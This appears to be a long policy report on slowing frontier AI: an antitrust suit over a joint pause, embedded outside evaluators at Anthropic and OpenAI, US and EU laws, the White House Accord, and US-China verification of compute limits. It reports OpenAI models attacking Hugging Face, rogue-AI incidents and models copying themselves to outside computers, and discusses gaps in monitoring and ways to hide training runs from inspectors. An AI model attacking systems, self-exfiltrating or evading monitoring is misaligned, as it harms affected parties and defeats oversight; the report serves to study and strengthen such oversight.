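Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had publicly agreed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Sam Altman endorsed pacing and matched the promise on evaluators, but did not say how much OpenAI would slow down. He also thought the companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or new laws. The leaders had announced a preference for the joint pause in the payoff table, but had not created any way to detect or punish a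 company that carried on.

Governments were less receptive. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, so a Chinese developer that joined a slowdown on those terms would be agreeing to stay behind.

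OpenAI's proposal of 30 November comes closer to a rule. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each successive capability threshold, starting with evidence that they can monitor their models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI argues that shared thresholds would keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. That is the right problem to address, but the proposal requires an agreement between companies, which may be illegal.

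### The antitrust lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which gave customers less for their money.

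The complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September but also cites a statement that senior employees of several developers signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint, which they call a shortcut, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

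US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that slow down at the same time, each for its own reasons, haven't necessarily made such an agreement. The public posts are fairly weak evidence of an illegal deal because the leaders praised a goal without setting a pace. But a firmer agreement may be illegal even if the companies mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe.

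When companies draft a shared red line, a vague promise to pace development is legally safer, but nobody can enforce it. An agreement not to train any model below a log-perplexity of 0.70, with penalties for violations, would be much more useful but also much easier for a plaintiff to prove. The plaintiffs prefer that each company slow down alone, but in the payoff table, a company that does so earns nothing if the other continues.

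Amodei's waiver would solve only part of this problem if it covered conversations about safety but not an agreement to limit development. Congress could exempt such an agreement, or a regulator could set the limit, so that companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with their rivals. A government limit would also bind a developer that refused to join an agreement.

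## Independent auditors and binding law

OpenAI's employees decided how to test the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, how closely to supervise them, and, after the attack, how soon to resume training. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points out that state attorneys general had already obtained commitments from the company about such decisions.

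Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, makes a broader version of this complaint. It accepts that developers know the technology best and should advise on the rules, but argues that companies that might gain from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. It also says that over the past year developers have retreated from safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted their own requirements. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the clearest example of such a retreat.

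### What an outside checker can see

Suppose a developer's policy is to stop using any model that copies itself to an outside computer in more than 5 of 100 attempts. Outsiders could check this in three ways.

| Kind of check | What the checker sees | What the checker can establish | What the checker may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The finished model, for days or weeks | How often the model copies itself in a test | What the model did during training or inside the company |
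| Audit of compliance | Test records, written decisions and staff | Whether the company ran the test and stopped when its policy said so | Dangers that the policy doesn't mention |
| Embedded evaluation | Much of what the company's own risk staff see, for months | Whether the model copied itself in everyday use, and whether anyone noticed | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

None of these checks allows the outside auditor to stop a model. The auditor can only report its findings, and often needs the company's permission to do so.

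Pre-release testing is the most established form of independent auditing. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time.

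Auditors would still miss some risks if they had more time with the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

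An audit checks whether a company follows its own policy, so a developer that promises little will pass easily. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly as much access as an employee, can look for problems that neither the policy nor the standard tests cover.

### The evaluators' conditions

Six days after Dario Amodei offered to admit embedded evaluators, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter on what would make such an arrangement credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

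- Independence: no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings.
- Variety: each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Transparency: evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may request redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
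- Protection from retaliation: evaluators should be safe from vengeful lawsuits and confident of their funding even if their conclusions are unflattering.
- Access: evaluators should have the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable work, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

More than 100 people signed, all in a personal capacity. They include Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also signed, although they disagree sharply about how soon AI could become dangerous. The heads of several organisations that developers might hire as evaluators signed too, and they have an interest in good terms for evaluators.

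The letter does not ask for any power to halt a model or oblige a company to act on evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered

Anthropic has nearly met its September commitment with one organisation, METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover. The power to redact still matters, as Anthropic showed when it redacted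 parts of METR's earlier study of the company's research.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Excluding the design goes beyond the letter's exceptions and could hide something important. 80,000 Hours wants Congress to ask OpenAI for its evidence on whether looped transformers, which pass a model's intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, make models harder to monitor. Without access to the design, METR would struggle to examine that question at Anthropic.

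Anthropic's other evaluators have far less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. Sam Altman had matched Amodei's promise in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

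- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

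Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

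Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes another restriction, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it, though it could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. This conclusion seems right, because OpenAI largely decides where the assessors look and whom they meet, even though they have real access to training records and unreleased models.

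Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe those two will be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

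### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and scarce expertise

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence, is full of loopholes. Evaluators must disclose on its checklist whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether anyone has a job that ended last month, past consulting work or a pending offer. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its share offering was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.

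AEF-1 also permits some ties between an evaluator and competitors of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify the firm for it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an evaluator partly owned by a rival is in an awkward position whether its report is critical or favorable.

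Other fields manage conflicts of interest through disclosure and recusal. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Disclosure and recusal suit AI better than a complete ban on former employees, because many people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier developer.

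Disclosure does little to change an evaluator's hope of being invited back. METR's Rif Saurous told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). An expert panel that advised Governor Gavin Newsom suggested in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. If companies also paid into a common fund instead of paying their auditor directly, an auditor wouldn't lose its next contract over a harsh report.

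Assigned auditors would still need skills that few people have. Apollo's team at OpenAI has six members and will stay for four months. If six developers each hosted four teams of that size, the audits would require 144 specialists at once. Developers can usually pay these specialists more than auditing organizations can. Public funding for training and salaries would help, but slowly. In the meantime, a regulator could send the few available teams to the developers closest to a threshold.

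A more immediate remedy for confidentiality is to let a government read what the public can't. ARI (2026) proposes that developers file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on how far they have automated AI research, and report any material change within four business days. A regulator could then compare the full evidence with the published version and see whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

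### What the laws require

The laws in the table apply mainly to developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute.

| Law | Sets a capability limit? | Developer must set one? | Requires an outside check? | Reaches internal use? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | No | Yes, if it signs the code | The code usually requires outside evaluators, with exceptions | Partly, for models headed for the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
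| California, SB 53 | No | Yes | No, but the developer must describe any use of outside assessors | Yes, through regular risk summaries to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Yes | No | Yes, on similar lines to SB 53 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No, they concern the auditors themselves | No | None for crossing a threshold |

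Illinois's SB 315 is similar to SB 53 but also appears to require developers to hire an outside auditor. None of these laws prohibits a developer from crossing a government-defined capability threshold.

The European code comes closest. Its signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they write themselves, so each company chooses where its red line sits. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, never defines the term.

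SB 53 makes a company's own promises partly enforceable. A large developer must publish its safety framework, including its thresholds, and can be fined for not following it. But it may change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons, so Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause under such a law. The fines are also small. A single violation carries a fine of up to $1 million in California, while the European maximum for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion.

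The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version dropped this prohibition and follows California's disclosure rules.

SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with the supply of auditors. AB 1405 concerns a public registry, and SB 813 concerns the organisations that verify AI systems. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom brought forward the start of laws that create the registry and set standards for auditors. His panel's proposals go much further. They include mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and power for the government to limit the use of AI to design AI. Legislators could introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December.

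States can use older laws against a developer after something has gone wrong. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under consumer protection and public nuisance law. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack only one of 80 known incidents. If the state wins, a judge could impose limits that no legislature has written, but they would bind only OpenAI and would come after the harm.

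### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it.

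On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from reaching computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
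| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor can do the job. Each company hires its own auditor, and the announced milestones do not specify what access the auditor will have or what must happen after a bad report. A company could meet every date by hiring a firm that reads documents for a week. The Accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November agreements. But those agreements offer less than Altman had promised before he signed the Accord.

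### The prospects of a federal law

Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly make a case for binding limits in two 2026 articles in the online journal Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they propose constraining how companies develop and deploy frontier models, in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit.

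As with the two companies deciding whether to pause, restraint makes more sense when each side can see what the other is doing, and auditable rules would make that easier. Limits on the development process also avoid some of the problems with capability tests. An auditor may be unable to prove that a model can't build its own successor, but can check whether a training run started before the required review had finished.

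Congress could write such rules, but the president can veto them. 80,000 Hours counts at least 250 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, the Senate's delaying tactic. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably overcome a filibuster, but that overriding a veto would be quite hard unless Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use.

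He suggests ways around the veto. Congress could pass narrow bipartisan measures, perhaps including whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports. It could attach funding for AI oversight to bills the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could question nominees, and committees could make company staff testify under oath, for example about which models they are training. None of these steps would set a red line, though sworn testimony could provide evidence for one.

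Bolder proposals differ on who would draw the line:

- Amodei's outline of 30 November would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. It also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).
- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months. Examiners would work inside companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants.
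- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI permanently.

Amodei's waiting period is the easiest to check because it depends on dates. It would also slow automated research more reliably than a simple sign-off. A ban on superintelligence would need a definition that testers could apply before anyone had built a superintelligent system.

A federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. OpenAI proposed a framework in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that it specified preemption, which would override state laws, far more fully than thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption before the other parts, SB 53 could lose its force before anything replaced it.

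Opponents of binding rules doubt that the government would regulate well. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and warn against an apparatus that could concentrate power in a few companies. They would start by giving the government more information and defining thresholds for automated research in advance. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that tighter state control would put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. The tests are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results are little guide to how a model behaves outside the test settings, so a law could lock in a poor measurement for years.

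These are good reasons to let a regulator update its tests and to give companies a right of appeal, but weaker reasons to have no law, because the government already intervenes without one designed for the purpose. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used an export order on 12 June to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back 18 days later. The company said the order contained no specific details of the security concern. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proportionate remedies and protection against capture by industry.

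An executive order the same month required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House decided to keep that framework secret. She accepts that officials may need to classify their tests, but wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as officials have long done in export rules for encryption and computer hardware. A published threshold would limit officials as well as companies, since a developer below it could challenge an order to shut down.

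## Verifying limits between countries

An American regulator could send examiners into OpenAI, but not into DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the United States and China agreed on a red line, each would need its own way to check that the other was complying. Diplomats call this verification, and it is harder for some kinds of red line than for others.

### What a rival can observe

| Red line | What a rival can see from outside | What it can learn only with access |
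|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Large buildings, power use, chip purchases | What the chips are calculating |
| Threshold for biological or cyber capability | Released models, which anyone can test | What unreleased models can do |
| Ban on fully automated research | Perhaps an unusually fast run of better models | Who chose and approved the experiments |
| Required security level for weights | Guarded buildings and published rules | Whether the defences work |

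A compute cap is the easiest of these to verify because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The next table shows what a developer would need to reach three possible caps in 29 days, if each chip averages 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second.

| Cap in FLOP | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
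| 10^26 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |

The largest of these training runs uses as much power as more than 100,000 American homes, so satellite images would probably show its cooling equipment. The smallest would fit in an ordinary office building. A low cap gives more protection against dangerous models, but violations would be much harder for a rival country to detect.

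Limits on capabilities are hard to verify because a capability shows up only in testing, and a government could submit a weaker model for the test. Automated research is even harder to detect, because ten thousand AI agents planning experiments produce much the same traffic as ten thousand customers asking for coding help, and each small experiment can stay below any compute threshold. Negotiators would do better to choose a rule that can be checked against dated records, such as Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

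Weight security raises a different problem, because a country that fully demonstrated its defences would help its rival defeat them. Each government also has mixed motives, since it would like the other's weights to be safe from terrorists and criminals, but perhaps not from its own spies.

### Turning a goal into a claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this problem. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, published it on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the US-based political scientist Jeffrey Ding. They draw on past cooperation to assess what the two countries could check and where the limits lie. They think verification could let the countries cooperate on more risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

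Verification depends largely on turning a broad goal into a concrete claim that an outsider can check. "People stay in control of AI research" is too vague. A more concrete claim might be that between March and June, no AI agent at a certain site started a training run above 10^22 FLOP unless a named person had approved it a day earlier. An inspector could test that claim by comparing the times in two logs.

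Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Roughly, the first includes inspectors and whistleblowers, the second includes mathematical evidence about a calculation, and the third includes monitoring built into chips and data centres. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the researchers expect that finding arrangements both governments accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They present the paper as a basis for dialogue in preparation for more capable systems, so it is still some way from a treaty ready to sign.

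### The tools

| Tool | What it proves | What it reveals to the inspector | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds each listed chip, and where | The country's declared computing power | Only in pieces, such as export records |
| Data-centre inspection | That the listed chips are there, and roughly how busy they are | Equipment, layout and staff | The methods exist, but no US-China agreement permits it |
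| Hardware that records workloads | How much work each chip did, and of what kind | Anything from a coded summary to full detail | Early versions, probably none that could resist a state |
| Partial re-running | That a declared training run happened as described | Code, data and weights, unless a sealed computer does the work | In small-scale research |
| Joint testing | That a model has at least a certain ability | The model's strengths and the test questions | Between friendly governments |
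| Whistleblowers | Little alone, but they can tell inspectors where to look | Whatever the employee knows | Legal protection in some places |
| National intelligence | That a suspicious site or purchase exists | Only what spies and satellites can find | Yes |

To create a chip register, factories would give each advanced chip a serial number and report its buyer. Every later owner would report where the chip was and when they sold or scrapped it. Such a register is practical because few companies can make these chips. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose locating them by combining supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption data and intelligence.

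Inspectors could then visit a data centre, match the serial numbers to the register and compare the electricity meter with the declared workload. If the operator says that half the chips are idle but the site is running at nearly full power, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods like these, plus staff interviews, would make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. That seems right for sites inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, because self-reporting by chips isn't yet reliable.

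Recording hardware would reduce the need for people on site. A device in or beside each chip could regularly record how much work the chip had done and store a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can turn it back into the weights, but if the operator later shows inspectors different weights, the codes won't match. A monitor on the network cables could also help distinguish training from ordinary use, since chips exchange far more data when they train a model together.

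The host would worry that the device contained a back door, and the inspecting country would worry that the host had tampered with it. Both need to trust how it was built, so Shih and colleagues discuss research that the two sides could carry out in a way both trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also consider verification a suitable area for cooperation between rivals, because the work need not reveal much about how to build better models.

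Partial re-running checks what a company says about a particular training run. The company saves the weights at, say, 1,000 points during training and hands over fingerprints of them all before it knows which parts of the run will be checked. The inspector then picks ten of the intervals between saves at random. For each, a trusted computer starts from the saved weights, repeats the training on the declared data and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. The check allows small differences because chips round numbers slightly differently.

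Re-running 10 of the 1,000 training intervals, chosen at random, takes about 1 percent of the computation used in the original run. If the company lied about 200 intervals, the inspector has an 89 percent chance of catching it. If it lied about one, the chance is 1 percent. If the company trained a second model on other chips, re-running the declared one would reveal nothing about it.

The inspector also doesn't need to see the weights. With the cryptographic methods that Lawfare describes, one country could run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with evidence that it had used the right program and data. At present, producing this evidence often takes thousands of times as much computing as the original calculation, so for a frontier training run, a sealed computer that both sides have examined is more realistic.

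Of these tools, only joint testing directly measures a capability. Testers from both countries could agree on a set of cyber tasks, confirm the model's fingerprint and watch the model attempt the tasks. Because the developer might have tuned the model to fail, a high score would be much more informative than a low one. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese regulators already require models to be registered and tested, and expects both countries to benefit from sharing tests and safeguards. The two countries could start by sharing methods and keep the most dangerous test questions to themselves.

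Whistleblowers can report what no instrument records, such as a manager's order to leave a project out of the logs. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware mechanisms. But an engineer who reports a secret project to a foreign inspector may face prosecution for espionage at home, and the risk would be especially serious for a Chinese engineer. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anybody's permission, but they have trouble using it publicly because an accusation can expose the source.

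### Sampling, and the chips outside the register

Inspectors can't examine everything that a million chips do, so they would have to sample. Suppose the recorders divide the work into chip-hours, each one hour's work by one chip, and 1 percent of these are undeclared work. An inspector picks n chip-hours at random and can always recognise undeclared work. The chance of finding at least one case is

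1 − 0.99^n

If 1 percent of a country's chips are doing undeclared work, an inspector who checks a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of them. The chance falls to 78 percent if the inspector recognises undeclared work only half the time. The size of the country's chip stock makes almost no difference to these figures, which is why sampling is attractive.

However, in a country with a million H100-class chips running all year, 1 percent of the chip-hours amounts to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. A single run of 10^24 FLOP would take up only 0.008 percent of the chip-hours, and the inspector would need about 38,000 samples for the same 95 percent chance of detecting it. That is too many to check by hand, but software could do it if the recorders are reliable.

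The method cannot detect the use of hidden chips. Suppose the same country keeps another 20,000 chips in an undeclared building, where they could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The inspector could examine every registered chip-hour and find nothing wrong, because the hidden chips' work isn't on the list she samples from.

Inspectors could instead check the supply records for missing chips. If factories made 1,050,000 chips, owners registered a million and recyclers destroyed 30,000, then 20,000 are missing. But a 2 percent error in the production figure could create or hide a gap that large. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, and so does domestic production, since China could undercount its own factories' output.

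The remaining defence is to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that supply records have a 50 percent chance of exposing the hidden site, satellites 30 percent and employees 20 percent. If these chances are independent, all three miss the site 28 percent of the time, so the country gets caught 72 percent of the time. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to pause, a 2-point penalty was enough to deter cheating once inspectors caught more than half of violations. Verification can therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, provided the penalty is large enough.

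### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in uninspected buildings at the same complex. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state hasn't declared, and lets them test dust for traces of uranium. A secret training run leaves no such traces, so AI inspectors would depend more on records and informants.

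China already accepts some nuclear inspections. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how the IAEA works alongside two Chinese bodies within Communist Party-led ministries. According to the essay, full regulatory independence is unrealistic in China, but this arrangement has still produced technical checks and so could be a model for AI. However, as recognised nuclear powers, China and the United States each choose which civil facilities to open to the IAEA, and neither lets it inspect its weapons. Both governments may see frontier AI as more like weapons than power stations, and so keep it closed to inspectors.

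Chemical weapons are a closer match in one respect, because the chemicals also have ordinary commercial uses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, both countries admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to private factories. The host can shroud sensitive equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. Inspections of data centres could follow the same procedure.

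The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, a power that Scher and colleagues want for AI. Members appear never to have used it, and a US law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force used sarin after that. As in Iraq, it was easier to check what the government had declared than to find what it had left out.

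The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

The most encouraging precedent for untested instruments comes from verifying limits on underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting these tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country took their own equipment to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The treaty entered into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one small data centre, chosen because it is unimportant, long before either government had to rely on the results.

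### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the major AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* interprets the letter as a request for verification technology, which would let both countries slow down without naive trust. IFP's recommendations, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, include using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Preparing now makes sense even for a government that is unsure about slowing AI, because otherwise it would have to wait for the tools after deciding to slow down.

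The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred term.

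War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any verification or enforcement. It compares both to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures help rivals avoid misunderstandings, but they are voluntary, and Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such agreement in 2023.

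An incident channel could still be a step toward limits. The analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, Beijing would want to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Agreeing on which incidents require notification would give the two countries their first shared threshold, though crossing it would only trigger a phone call.

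Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Doing so would be very hard, since an outsider can't tell a commander who weighs a decision from one who approves whatever the software suggests.

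The officials' own meeting was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports do not settle whether it took place.

### What each side wants

American officials want to talk about risks while keeping their lead. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Afterwards he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

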